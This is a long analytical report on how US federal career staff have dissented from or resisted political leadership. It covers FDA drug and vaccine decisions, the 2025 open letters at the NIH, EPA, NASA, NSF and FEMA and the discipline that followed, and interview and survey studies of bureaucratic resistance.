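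Two days before Califf decided, Unger wrote to him again. By then Unger seems mainly to have wanted his objection in the file. He wrote that the record should reflect there was "no scientific basis" for Woodcock's conclusion, according to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. The FDA approved eteplirsen that month and released the internal documents.

CQ Roll Call reported that Unger feared the decision would set a precedent, and he was at least partly right. The FDA later approved two more Sarepta drugs because they, too, raised dystrophin. The trial meant to confirm the benefit of those two drugs to patients missed its main goal in 2025. European regulators had refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. This evidence favors the reviewers' doubts over Woodcock's optimism, though it doesn't prove that eteplirsen helps no one.

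### The Covid vaccine guidance, 2020

In the fall of 2020, FDA staff resisted the White House over the standard for authorizing Covid vaccines. No company had yet applied to sell one, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3. The agency's vaccine center, led by career official Peter Marks, drafted guidance asking companies that sought emergency authorization to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. Serious vaccine reactions usually appear within about six weeks, so two months would catch most of them. The requirement would also rule out an authorization before the election.

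The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. Trump said that it sounded political and that he might not approve it. But the FDA had already told the companies what it expected, and on October 6 it included the two-month standard in the briefing papers for a public meeting of its vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called it a "political hit job".

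The staff had several advantages over Graham and Unger. Stephen Hahn, the commissioner Trump had appointed, supported them. The leading manufacturers had publicly promised not to seek authorization too early, because a vaccine that people distrusted would be of little use to them. Marks had said in August that he would resign if the administration approved a vaccine before it was shown to be safe and effective, and his resignation just before an election would have been front-page news. Few people could have credibly replaced him. Carpenter's work on reputation would predict that politicians give way under conditions close to these.

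Critics of the staff can reasonably argue that a two-month wait was a judgment about how much risk to accept, and that elected officials are entitled to a say in such judgments. The White House also routinely reviews important guidance. They can also point out that waiting was dangerous, since more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid by mid-November. Pfizer announced strong results on November 9 but did not have enough follow-up data to apply until November 20. However, tens of millions of healthy people were about to take the vaccine, and a safety problem discovered after a rushed authorization could have led to many more deaths by discouraging others from getting vaccinated.

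### When the reviewers are wrong

Woodcock's complaint about eteplirsen is an old criticism of the whole agency. The public can identify the victims of a dangerous drug and blame the reviewers who approved it, but people who die waiting for a good drug that the FDA has delayed rarely know that it would have saved them. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for another trial. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 partly because AIDS patients had protested that the agency was too slow.

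These cases give only limited support to the idea that staff are always too cautious. Plan B's reviewers wanted wider access than their leaders did. Graham thought the officials who approve new drugs were too lenient. In 2024, Marks himself overruled reviewers to expand the approval of Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy for Duchenne, although its main trial had failed. The next year, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after taking it, and the FDA withdrew its approval for patients like them. The reviewers had mainly objected that the evidence of benefit was weak, so the deaths don't exactly prove them right, but they do show the harm that can follow when a drug is approved on weak evidence.

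Famous disputes are also a poor sample, because nobody writes about the many times a senior official corrected a reviewer and was plainly right. It also matters what the overruling official disagreed with. Woodcock mostly accepted her staff's measurements and disagreed about how much evidence a dying child's family should have to wait for. The law does not define "reasonably likely", so someone has to decide what it means, and a senior official who signs the decision is at least accountable for it. Telling a reviewer to change the numbers would have been much worse.

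### The vaccine center since 2025

Marks lost his job in March 2025, a few weeks after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary. An official told him to resign or be fired. In his resignation letter, Marks accused Kennedy of wanting staff to confirm his "misinformation and lies" about vaccines. He later said he had refused to let Kennedy's team edit the government's database of reported vaccine injuries. The health department said Marks had no place at the FDA if he would not support its plans for science and transparency. His threat to leave had helped him in 2020 because his commissioner and the companies were on his side and an election was near, but in 2025 the administration wanted him gone.

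The first clash over a vaccine decision was already under way. FDA staff were ready to approve Novavax's Covid vaccine by the April 1 deadline, but the agency let the deadline pass. According to press reports, Sara Brenner, then one of its top officials, intervened. In May the administration put Vinay Prasad, a professor and well-known critic of the FDA, in charge of the vaccine center. Reviewers recommended approving the Novavax vaccine, and later a new one from Moderna, for everyone aged 12 and over, but Prasad limited both to people over 65 and younger people with a condition that raised their risk.

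He explained this in a signed memo, which the FDA released with the reviews that summer. He argued that most Americans had already had Covid, a vaccination or both, so healthy young people had little to gain and even rare side effects might outweigh the benefit. He and Marty Makary, the new commissioner, wanted companies to run new placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults under 65. This was not a fringe position, since several European countries already recommended Covid boosters mainly for older or sicker people. The stronger objection is that he changed the standard after the companies had finished the trials the FDA had asked for. Outsiders could read all this in the memos within weeks, but the limits stayed. A company with a restricted approval also has little reason to sue the agency that granted it.

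In February 2026 the FDA went further and refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine. Prasad signed the refusal letter, which said Moderna should have compared its vaccine with the best one available for older people instead of a standard flu shot. A refusal at this stage leaves the public with less evidence than an ordinary rejection, because the staff never write full reviews that someone would have to overrule. The FDA reversed itself within about a week of Moderna publishing the letter.

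Reviewers then examined the vaccine, and their findings came out in June before a meeting of outside advisers. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, emphasized the shortcomings they found in the data. Kansteiner (2026), in *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot*, thought the same review was good news for the company. The staff were evidently not just promoting a vaccine that their former boss, Prasad, had tried to stop. He had left the FDA for a second time that spring. The advisers backed the vaccine unanimously, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

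The officials who sign these memos have changed often. At least five people led the drug center during 2025. One of them, Richard Pazdur, a career regulator of cancer drugs, announced his retirement about three weeks after taking the job. On September 8, 2026, the FDA permanently appointed its acting heads for drugs and vaccines (Associated Press, *FDA fills four senior roles*, 2026). The agency also has more than 1,000 open jobs after the departures of 2025 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026), which leaves fewer people to write the reviews.

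The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. Makary resigned in 2026, and Kyle Diamantas led the agency temporarily from May. Trump's nominee, Heidi Overton, told senators in September that she would "follow the law" on key decisions (Gardner, *FDA nominee Overton parries vaccine questions at Senate hearing*, 2026), but the White House withdrew her nomination in November. On November 30 Kennedy announced that Brenner would return as acting commissioner and said she had "the respect of career staff" (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026). He also named Jeffrey Vacirca deputy commissioner for drugs (RAPS, *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*).

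Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. Senators would then lose the leverage Clinton and Murray used over Plan B, because an acting commissioner needs no confirmation vote. But Democrats will control the next Congress, as Gardner (2026) notes in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*. Their committees will be able to subpoena the reviews and memos that the FDA doesn't publish, including those on products it refused.

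## The open letters of 2025 compared across agencies

An FDA reviewer who disagrees with a drug decision can write a signed memo that stays in the file. Most government scientists have no equivalent, and in the summer of 2025 staff at five agencies published open letters instead. The letters appeared within eleven weeks of each other and made similar complaints. EPA leaders dismissed some of the signers, but leaders at NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) punished none. No agency is known to have dropped a major policy because of its staff's letter.

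### The five letters

NIH staff published the first letter, the Bethesda Declaration, on June 9. According to Fortune (2025), they modeled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 open letter against Covid lockdowns that Jay Bhattacharya, now the NIH's director, helped write. More than 300 current and former employees signed at first, about 90 of them by name. They objected to political interference in research grants, weaker peer review, limits on work with foreign scientists, a cap on overhead payments to universities, and staff cuts. They also argued that canceling a $5 million study when it is 80 percent complete wastes $4 million instead of saving $1 million.

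EPA employees' *Declaration of Dissent* (2025) followed on June 30, addressed to the administrator, Lee Zeldin, with copies to Congress. The signers accused him of using agency channels for partisan messages, ignoring science to benefit polluters, abandoning poor and minority communities, breaking up the research office and making staff afraid. Some of this is close to whistleblowing, such as the claim that Zeldin's office might have broken the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees. Other passages oppose lawful policies, such as the withdrawal of support for electric cars. The signers said they had acted in a personal capacity, on their own time and without agency resources. The NIH organizers also described their protest as personal.

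The next two letters came in the week of July 21. Nearly 300 current and former NASA employees, many of them anonymous, warned in the Voyager Declaration that budget and staff cuts would endanger crews and end missions that Congress had funded. At the NSF, which pays for university research, 149 employees wrote to Zoe Lofgren of the House Science Committee about canceled grants, withheld money and political screening of proposals, and all but the president of their union local signed anonymously.

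The last letter, on August 25, came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the disaster agency within the Department of Homeland Security. More than 180 people signed this "Katrina Declaration", 36 of them by name. They complained to Congress about spending restrictions, cuts to disaster prevention and censorship of climate science, according to Scientific American's *EPA Fires ‘Dissent’ Statement Signers*.

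About six in ten of the EPA employees who signed gave their names, and the agency put those named signers on leave on July 3. The later signers had seen this happen, and only roughly one in five at FEMA and one person at the NSF gave their names. Fear of similar punishment is a likely reason, but it can't be the only one, because only about a quarter of the first NIH signers gave their names, and they signed before any agency had punished anyone.

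### How many people signed at the EPA

Reports of the number of EPA signers range from about 270 to more than 600 because they count different groups. CBS News' *EPA puts 139 employees on leave* gives a total of 620 signatures and cites a count by Jeremy Berg, a former editor of Science, who found more than 170 named EPA employees and another 100 anonymous ones. Eos' *Dissenting EPA Scientists Placed on Leave* counts more than 300 EPA employees among the signers, including 170 who gave their names. The other signers were probably supporters from outside the agency. Later articles that mention 600 EPA employees, or report that most of the employees who signed did so anonymously, seem to have mistaken the total number of signers for the number of EPA employees who signed.

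*Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter* (Bogardus, 2025) uses internal emails to describe how the agency made its own list of signers. The day after the letter came out, an official color-coded 215 names and found that 160 belonged to current employees. The organizers took the names off their website, but EPA officials recovered them from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Michael Molina, a political appointee, wrote to colleagues that he had "screen shots of every name" on his phone. Officials then removed former employees, union representatives and names they couldn't identify from the list. They put 145 people on leave on July 3, according to an internal summary, although the agency's public figure was 139.

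### Leave, suspension and dismissal

The notices described the leave as paid and not disciplinary, but the EPA said publicly that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for career staff "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging and undercutting the administration's agenda". Officials searched the signers' computers and email accounts and made them answer a survey about whether they had used government resources to sign.

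The EPA's own specialists had already advised against punishing the signers. According to a letter from House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026), the director of the ethics office wrote on July 1 that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights", and on July 2 an employment lawyer, Nathanael Nichols, told senior officials that the open letter was probably protected speech. Nichols warned that acting against the signers "would present significant legal risk", according to Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026). Zeldin testified in April 2026 that he had "acted on the advice of counsel". The known emails do not support him, though he may have received other advice that has not become public.

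The EPA extended the leave several times. By the fall it had cleared some signers, reprimanded others and suspended most of the rest for two weeks without pay. It also dismissed people over several months, which is partly why the counts differ. On August 29 the nonprofit Stand Up for Science, which had helped organize the letter, knew of five dismissals and four notices of proposed removal. By the end of October, the employees' union had counted six dismissals of probationary employees and ten proposed removals of others. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) put the total at around 15 that December, including seven people on probation.

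In 2026, Democrats in Congress gave two different figures for how many people Zeldin had dismissed. On June 30, 22 senators counted 20, seven of them on probation, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), which followed up one that 17 senators had sent Zeldin in 2025. The senators also wrote that the EPA had suspended everyone else it put on leave, which overlooks the people it cleared or only reprimanded. About two weeks later, House members wrote that Zeldin had dismissed "at least 16", citing Bogardus's article, but the article's figures add up to 16 only if all ten proposed removals went through. The range of 15 to 20 dismissals is therefore safer than any single number.

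In one dismissal notice, the EPA (2025) explained its reasons for firing an employee who dealt with the public. The employee had the highest performance rating and no disciplinary record. The deciding official considered both but found the misconduct too serious for a lighter penalty. The official said the employee held a "trust-sensitive position", had not supported the letter's claims with enough data, and took no responsibility for signing. The notice lists Nichols, the lawyer who had warned against such discipline, as the agency's contact for an appeal.

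Legal protection seems to have affected which signers suffered most. Union officials who signed told Bogardus that the EPA either never put them on leave or soon took them off it. Federal labor law protects union representatives who speak for employees. Seven dismissed probationary employees complain that the EPA chose them because they had few protections. Their case would be stronger if the EPA dismissed a larger share of its probationary signers than of its other signers, but the public counts do not show how many signers were on probation.

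### The appeals

Six of the dismissed EPA employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025. They included a biologist, an epidemiologist and a lawyer, and had worked at the agency for one to four decades. They argue that the agency violated their freedom of speech, retaliated against them for their perceived politics and punished them more harshly than others who signed the same letter. By April 2026, whistleblower groups were also representing dozens of suspended signers, and reported 15 complaints to the Office of Special Counsel.

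Probationary employees generally can't take such cases to the board. Lucas (2026) reported in *EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue Over Firing* that the seven sued in federal courts in Washington and Illinois at the end of June. Another signer, agency adviser Warn Betanzo, had sued a week earlier. She is challenging both her dismissal and the "zero tolerance" policy itself, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which represents her.

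In September 2026 the union AFGE sued over the EPA's decision to end its labor contract. The union alleges that the agency ended the contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). The EPA canceled the contract in August 2025, a few weeks before the first dismissals, and without it the union couldn't file grievances for the signers. But dozens of other agencies also canceled contracts under the same presidential orders, so the timing alone is weak evidence of that motive.

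Neither the board nor a court appears to have ruled on any of the dismissals yet. Even if the signers win, they will have been without their jobs for a year or more.

### Can staff publicly oppose an elected program?

The EPA argues that voters chose a president who had promised deregulation, and that career staff are not entitled to undercut that choice. Zeldin called the letter "riddled with misinformation", and the agency said he makes decisions after its staff have briefed him on the latest research. Lucas, writing in the conservative Daily Signal, described the signers' lawsuits as another case of "federal bureaucrats challenging elected leaders". The EPA's argument has some force against this letter, because so much of the letter is about policy. An administrator might also reasonably worry that people will distrust an agency whose community liaisons say it is endangering them.

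But criticizing a policy is different from obstructing it. The dismissal notice is based on the employee's signing of the letter and contains no accusation that they refused work or did it badly. The EPA told Congress in April 2026 that its zero-tolerance policy covers conduct during "official work duty". If the signers wrote on their own time, as they say, the policy as the EPA described it would not apply to them. The senators wrote that the EPA had produced no evidence that anyone had used agency resources.

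The signers' strongest point under free speech law is that pollution rules are plainly a matter of public concern. But courts also consider disruption to the agency, and they let employers act on reasonable predictions of it. This is probably why the EPA emphasized public-facing jobs. The deciding official predicted that the employee's conduct "can adversely affect morale", while the employee replied that signing had not harmed any working relationship. A judge may accept the agency's reasoning for a communications officer but reject it for a biologist who never meets the public.

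### How the NIH responded

Bhattacharya had promised to make the NIH more open to dissent, and the Bethesda signers cited that promise in their letter's subtitle. According to Michigan Public (2025), he replied that they had "some fundamental misconceptions" about his policies but that respectful dissent in science is productive. At a hearing that June, Senator Patty Murray told him she expected none of the signers to face retaliation. He met some of them for a roundtable on July 21. No reprisals were publicly known by then.

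Jenna Norton, a lead organizer, managed research on kidney disease and health disparities. She had worn a mask at an earlier public event to hide her identity but signed the declaration by name. On November 13, 2025, her first day back after a government shutdown, the NIH put her on paid leave without explanation. She returned around the beginning of May 2026, after nearly six months. *NIH Vigils Newsletter 5/9/26* (2026), from 27 UNIHTED, a group of current and former NIH staff, reports that other employees returned with her. Some of them had worked in an office for research on sexual and gender minorities. The NIH had put them on leave in March 2025, three months before the declaration, so their leave is not evidence of reprisal for signing it.

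The declaration may not have been the immediate reason for Norton's leave either. She had continued to criticize the administration in public, including during the shutdown, and most of the other named signers kept working undisturbed. But after losing her duties for half a year without being told why, she may have trouble persuading colleagues that it is safe to speak.

The signers gained little from the NIH's tolerance. In a June 9, 2026 update to *The Bethesda Declaration*, Adams, Anjos Breeden and colleagues wrote that Bhattacharya had "largely ignored" what they told him at the roundtable. By their count, more than 600 NIH staff eventually signed the original declaration. The update had 74 signers, 39 of them named. The update is a long report by its signers, not a petition, so the smaller number is not evidence of a collapse in support. A department spokesperson said Bhattacharya was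 still willing to talk to them, according to Government Executive's *A year after sounding the alarm* (2026).

The NIH made one change that matched what the signers had asked for. When it canceled studies in early 2025, it gave researchers no time or money to withdraw patients safely. It later let them apply for money to close a study properly. The declaration may have helped, but the NIH was also facing lawsuits and complaints from universities. The agency has also restored thousands of canceled grants, often under court order, though more than 1,000 remain canceled.

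### What the five responses have in common

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) compared the outcomes in a statement that YubaNet (2026) published in May. PEER represents the six EPA employees who went to the board, so it has an interest in making the EPA look exceptional. The table combines PEER's findings with what happened to policy and budgets.

| Agency | Staff who signed | Treatment of signers | Later change in policy or budget |
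|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Over 300, later over 600 | One organizer on paid leave for nearly six months | Money to close canceled studies; Congress rejected a 40 percent budget cut |
| EPA | About 270 to 300 | About 145 on leave; most then suspended or reprimanded, 15 to 20 dismissed | No visible change in the policies the letter criticized; Congress rejected most of a proposed cut |
| NASA | Nearly 300 | No discipline | House appropriators rejected a 23 percent cut |
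| NSF | 149 | No discipline | None clearly linked to the letter |
| FEMA | More than 180 | Months of paid leave, then reinstatement | None clearly linked to the letter |

The NSF's restraint means little, because the only named signer was a union president. NASA and the NIH are better comparisons for the EPA because their employees also signed by name, under the same Constitution and whistleblower laws. Neither agency suspended signers in large numbers, which suggests that the EPA had a choice, as its own lawyers had told it.

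FEMA's treatment of its signers allows a rough comparison before and after a change of Homeland Security secretary. Scientific American reported that the agency put its 36 named signers on leave within days. In the spring of 2026, after Kristi Noem lost her job as secretary, FEMA reinstated 15 people who had been on leave for eight months. Some of the others may have returned earlier or left the agency. Neither the letter nor the law had changed since August, so the change of secretary is a plausible explanation for the reinstatements, though lawyers and Congress were also pressing FEMA.

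Five letters are too few to separate the effect of a leader from other differences between the cases. For example, the NIH signers mostly criticized how the agency awarded grants, whereas the EPA signers attacked Zeldin's whole program and accused him of breaking his oath. The comparison also lacks an otherwise similar agency whose staff wrote no letter, so there is no good way to tell which policies would have changed anyway.

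Congress's budget decisions are especially hard to credit to the letters. Congress gave the NIH $48.7 billion for fiscal 2026, an increase of $400 million, according to JD Supra's *Congress Rejects Cuts, but Control of NIH Is Weak*. The declaration gave members evidence from inside the agency. But *Senator Murray Slams Outrageous Political Retaliation at NIH*, a statement from Senator Patty Murray's office, shows that she was already organizing Democrats against the cuts at the NIH in February 2025, four months before the declaration. Medical research also has supporters in both parties, so Congress might have protected the NIH without any letter.

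The letters could still have effects later. Elizabeth Ginexi, a former NIH official who signed the 2026 update, gave written testimony to a House committee that June about the loss of scientists. In July, House Democrats asked Zeldin for his communications about the EPA signers and for the legal advice he said he had followed. As the minority, they could not subpoena this material, but a committee majority could.

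## What staff and appointees say in interviews and surveys

The open letters of 2025 came from the small share of staff who were willing to object in public. Interviews can also include people who resisted quietly or did as they were told. In the main interview studies, career staff describe very little resistance, while appointees describe a great deal.

### Golden's interviews with Reagan-era staff

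For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), Golden asked senior career staff at four agencies how they had responded to President Reagan. She interviewed 70 of the 78 people she approached, mostly in 1990 and 1991. All of them had joined their agency before Reagan took office, and about three-quarters had reached the Senior Executive Service. She promised anonymity and also asked about colleagues' behavior, so that people could report misconduct without confessing to it. One man told her he had perjured himself before Congress to protect his appointed boss, which suggests that at least some interviewees were frank.

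Golden sorted what she heard into exit, voice, loyalty and neglect. She counts deliberate slowness as voice, not neglect. She uses "neglect" for passive obedience, where people cooperate without conviction, and reports that it was common.

| Agency | Resistance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Almost none | Staff kept quiet and followed orders |
| Food and Nutrition Service | Almost none | Staff followed orders; appointees and consultants did most of the leaking |
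| Justice Department's Civil Rights Division | Constant argument before decisions; an estimated 25 or more resignations in protest | Lawyers argued the administration's side once it had decided |
| EPA | Three whistleblowers; only one of 21 senior interviewees regularly argued with appointees | Nearly everyone else cooperated |

The civil rights lawyers stood out. A group wrote a memo urging the department to support the tax authorities against Bob Jones University, a religious school that banned interracial dating and wanted to keep its tax exemption. About 100 staff signed a petition calling for the resignation of an appointee who had written that black children were more disruptive in class. The section that protected people in state institutions had 18 lawyers in 1979, and by 1984 only its chief and one other were left. But the lawyers Golden interviewed considered losing a case on purpose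 unthinkable. A few asked to be taken off cases they couldn't argue in good conscience.

Golden describes much less resistance at the EPA than the usual accounts do. The head of the noise office obeyed an order to abolish it, although he thought the result was tragic, and found other jobs for all his staff. Senior staff disliked Hugh Kaufman and the other whistleblowers, who they felt had damaged the agency's reputation. When Anne Gorsuch resigned, employees bought all the champagne in a nearby liquor store, but most of them had cooperated with her until then, although some had stopped working their customary long hours. This is hard to reconcile with the burst of enforcement that Wood found in early 1981, though Golden interviewed senior people in Washington and most inspectors worked elsewhere.

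Many told her that obeying elected leaders was part of the job. They also had reason to be afraid, because Gorsuch's aides kept lists of suspect employees, and the agency transferred or demoted some of them. One enforcement lawyer who missed a training retreat had to write an essay on who the EPA's clients were, and was reprimanded for answering "the public". Appointees also shut career staff out of meetings, so staff had less to leak.

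### Why the civil rights lawyers fought harder

Golden connects resistance to an agency's dominant profession and history, and to its career staff's confidence, esprit de corps and ideology.

Profession mattered because lawyers argue as part of their job and can usually find work outside government. Engineers at the highway agency thought their job was to supply evidence for other people's decisions. The Civil Rights Division employed only lawyers, while the other agencies employed several professions that often disagreed with one another.

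The civil rights division had a long record of winning in court, and its lawyers were confident enough to challenge appointees. The highway agency had become cautious after Congress ended its rule that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, and judges overturned some of its other rules. The civil rights lawyers were also close because they spent months together at trials away from Washington. EPA staff had once had similar ties, but by the 1980s the agency had grown too large for those ties to last.

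The evidence that ideology drives resistance is weaker. Twelve of the 17 people who answered Golden's questionnaire at the Civil Rights Division called themselves liberal, and none called themselves conservative. But staff at the Food and Nutrition Service were also liberal and barely resisted, which suggests that disagreeing with an administration is not enough to make people fight it. Because the division had all five features, Golden's four cases can't show which of the other features mattered most. She also found it easier to trace lawyers who had left government than other professionals, so her sample may exaggerate how often lawyers quit in protest.

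### The loyalty trap

The sociologist Jaime Kucinskas did her interviews during Trump's first term, so her subjects did not have to rely on old memories. *Walking the moral tightrope* (2023), a Hamilton College summary of her article with Yvonne Zylan, describes 127 interviews in three rounds between March 2017 and March 2020. Kucinskas spoke to 66 career staff and contractors, many of them at the EPA and the health, justice and state departments. She also interviewed 11 former employees, some of whom had worked under Gorsuch, to compare Trump's administration with earlier ones.

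Kucinskas had difficulty finding federal employees to interview. She described her methods to Grossmann (2024) in *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above*. Her teams collected 391 questionnaires at two protest marches in 2017, but only 12 were from federal employees willing to talk, and seven of those followed through. She found most of her other interviewees through professional contacts and their recommendations. Her interviewees described themselves as centrists or Democrats, and she spoke to no Republicans.

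Kucinskas identified only about five people in this group who resisted openly, though one would expect the group to resist more than most federal employees. One was a lawyer who told her superiors that an appointee's plan was illegal. She also refused to sign a document after someone had edited it to say the opposite of what she meant. She felt safe because a Republican appointee several levels above her was protecting her. Another kept doing his job as he saw fit while the post above him was vacant, but held back once an appointee filled it.

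Milder forms of resistance were more common. Some staff kept notes on conduct they thought improper, or avoided the words "climate change" when describing their projects. Others said they adjusted their vocabulary for every new administration, which is hard to call resistance. Kucinskas told Grossmann that few people reported working slowly on purpose, because that went against their idea of public service. But the Hamilton College summary says that staff with supportive colleagues were more likely to "subtly undermine or delay initiatives".

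Kucinskas calls her book about the study *The Loyalty Trap*. The publisher's description, in OOW Section's *New Piece*, defines the trap as a conflict between staff's commitment to nonpartisan service and the expectation that they follow political orders. In normal times an employee can do both. If an appointee orders something the employee believes is unlawful or harmful to the agency, obeying seems to betray the public, but objecting looks partisan. Most people in this position tried not to draw attention to themselves. One-fifth of the people Kucinskas interviewed at the start of the study had left the federal government by the end.

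### What Trump's appointees reported

James Sherk served on the White House Domestic Policy Council throughout Trump's first term and led the work on the Schedule F order. He then interviewed former appointees for the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, which argues that agencies should be able to dismiss career staff at will. He names none of the appointees and does not say how many he interviewed. To protect them, he writes "political appointees" even where only one person may have told him the story. But he says he had heard many of the stories at the time, and he includes some evidence against his own case. He writes that faithful staff were a majority or nearly one in most agencies, except at the EPA and the Civil Rights Division, where the vast majority seemed hostile.

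The most common complaint was that staff withheld information. EPA lawyers left major cases out of their weekly briefings so often that appointees searched public court records to find out what the agency was arguing. Other staff reportedly refused work or did it badly. Education Department appointees said they wrote almost all of a rule on sexual misconduct cases themselves because staff drafts were unusable.

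The best-documented story is a leak at the General Services Administration, which oversees most federal construction. In late 2019, the agency's lawyers received a draft order favoring traditional architecture. Its chief architect, a career official, emailed a scanned copy to outsiders under the heading "For your eyes only … for now." The draft reached the press within weeks. Separately, an information request turned up emails in which regional directors of the National Labor Relations Board celebrated their "resistance" to the board's general counsel.

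Other examples are weaker. A Labor Department unit of 10 to 15 people said it would need about a year to draft a rule. Appointees calculated that this was roughly one line of text per person per day, and thought a competent private lawyer could draft the rule in three weeks. Their calculation ignores legal research and cost estimates, which take much of the time, so it doesn't show that the delay was deliberate, though it may have been.

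Sherk also accuses FDA staff of misrepresenting the law in February 2020, when they said laboratories needed the agency's permission to use their own Covid tests. Health department officials later concluded that the FDA had no such authority, and a federal court ruled similarly in 2025. But the FDA had openly claimed this authority for decades, so its staff did not invent the claim to obstruct Trump.

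Sherk considers weak legal defense probably the most effective resistance tactic. Agencies normally win about two-thirds of the lawsuits against new rules, but the Trump administration lost most of its cases. He acknowledges that opponents chose sympathetic courts. Another likely reason for the losses is that a few overworked appointees were writing complicated rules with little help, and their distrust of the staff may have made this worse.

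### Why the accounts clash

Golden's book and Sherk's report both cover the EPA, the Civil Rights Division and the Food and Nutrition Service. The Civil Rights Division lawyers Golden interviewed thought asking to leave a case was the honorable alternative to sabotaging it. When Trump's appointees asked the division's education section for eight lawyers to work on a lawsuit accusing Yale of discriminating against Asian American applicants, none agreed. Sherk counts this as refusal, though appointees are short of a lawyer whether one refuses a case or asks to leave it.

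There may also have been more obstruction under Trump, because his appointees wanted to bring new kinds of lawsuits, which staff could delay by doing nothing. Reagan's appointees wanted fewer civil rights lawsuits, so lawyers who worked slowly would only have helped them.

At the Food and Nutrition Service, each side blames the other for trouble over school lunches. Golden's interviewees said Reagan's appointees had written and leaked new school lunch rules. Nearly 40 years later, Trump's appointees told Sherk that career staff had blocked a lunch rule by delaying it. A judge had struck the rule down in April 2020 over a procedural mistake, and the agency only had to publish a corrected proposal, which would take a few days. Staff took months, and time ran out. The appointees admitted they had been too busy with the pandemic to press the staff. The staff were presumably busy too, since schools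 had closed and children still needed meals. Dated drafts and emails might show whether anyone stalled on purpose, but Sherk cites none.

An appointee who receives a late draft has to guess the reason. The employee knows it, but may be unwilling to tell an interviewer or may not regard the delay as resistance. Golden's interviewees were also senior, while the EPA's whistleblowers held lower posts. None of the three studies systematically compared what appointees and their own staff said about the same piece of work.

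Both accounts could still be broadly accurate. Suppose that five in every 66 employees, the share Kucinskas found resisting openly, would obstruct a policy they disliked, and that a new rule needs work from 12 people. If obstructors are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of them works on the rule is about 61 percent. Appointees could then meet obstruction on most of their important projects even though more than nine in ten of their staff never obstruct anything. Kucinskas's sample is too unusual to estimate the real rate. Obstructors also probably cluster in certain offices, which would fit Sherk's remark that a few agencies were far worse than the rest.

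### The surveys of federal scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists has surveyed many more people than researchers could interview. It asks how often superiors interfered with scientists' work, rather than how often staff resisted their superiors.

| Year | Agency | Asked | Answered | Interference reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Fish and Wildlife Service | 1,410 | 414 (29%) | 20% told to improperly leave out or change technical information |
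| 2005 | NOAA's fisheries service | 460 | 124 (27%) | 24% told to do so |
| 2006 | FDA | 5,918 | 997 (17%) | 18% asked to do so for nonscientific reasons |
| 2007 | EPA | About 5,500 | 1,586 (29%) | 60% experienced some kind of political interference within five years |
| 2018 | 16 agencies | Over 63,000 | 4,211 (7%) | 631 people asked to omit the phrase "climate change" |

The EPA's 60 percent and the FDA's 18 percent are a poor way to rank the agencies, because the EPA figure covers a long list of possible incidents, some of them much less serious than an order to change a document. Only about 7 percent of the EPA scientists said they had frequently or occasionally received such an order. The figures also don't show who interfered, and at both agencies the superior who overruled a scientist was often another career official.

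Scientists also complained about political influence under a Democratic president. About 7,000 scientists at four agencies answered a survey in 2015, during the Obama administration. Between 46 and 73 percent of them, depending on the agency, thought political interests carried too much weight.

Most of the scientists who received these surveys did not respond, and those who did may not be representative. The FDA figure of 18.4 percent represents about 183 of the 997 scientists who responded. The share among all 5,918 scientists surveyed depends on how the other 4,921 would have answered.

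| If the silent scientists had received such requests | Share of all FDA scientists |
|---|---|
| Never | 3% |
| Half as often as those who answered | 11% |
| Equally often | 18% |
| Always | 86% |

The top and bottom rows are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule them out. People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer an advocacy group's survey, which would make 18 percent too high, but frightened people may not answer, which would make it too low. The count of 183 doesn't depend on the response rate, and that many requests to alter scientific documents would be a serious problem at any agency. For 2018, the same method gives a minimum of 1 percent for the request to omit "climate change", with an even wider possible range because so few people answered.

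### The dispute over legitimacy

Sherk argues that a career employee who blocks a lawful policy is using power that voters never gave her and can't easily take away. Career staff hold more than 99.8 percent of civilian federal jobs. If voters dislike a cabinet secretary, they can vote out the president who chose him, but they have no similar way to remove a career official. Sherk's example is Anthony Fauci, who became head of the government's infectious disease institute in 1984 and was still there under Biden, six presidents later. In fiscal 2020, agencies removed only about a quarter of one percent of their tenured staff for poor performance or misconduct.

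Sherk's argument is persuasive in the Yale case, which is a good test of it. The lawsuit came out of a two-year investigation, and enforcing the ban on racial discrimination was the education section's job. Supreme Court precedent then allowed universities to give some weight to race, which gave the section's lawyers a reason to argue against suing, but the department's leaders had already decided to sue. One lawyer who withdraws on grounds of conscience hardly hinders the government, but a whole section that withdraws effectively decides which laws the government will enforce. The department found lawyers elsewhere and sued Yale in 2020. The Biden administration dropped the case, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in cases about two other universities.

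Defenders of resistance reply that staff swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, and that Congress wrote the laws they carry out. Staff also owe something to the evidence, because the public relies on an agency's documents to be honest. The lawyer in Kucinskas's study who refused to sign the altered document is a strong example. An election gave the appointee the right to decide, and he could have signed the new version himself, but he had no right to present his view as hers. Her refusal kept the record accurate and left the decision with him.

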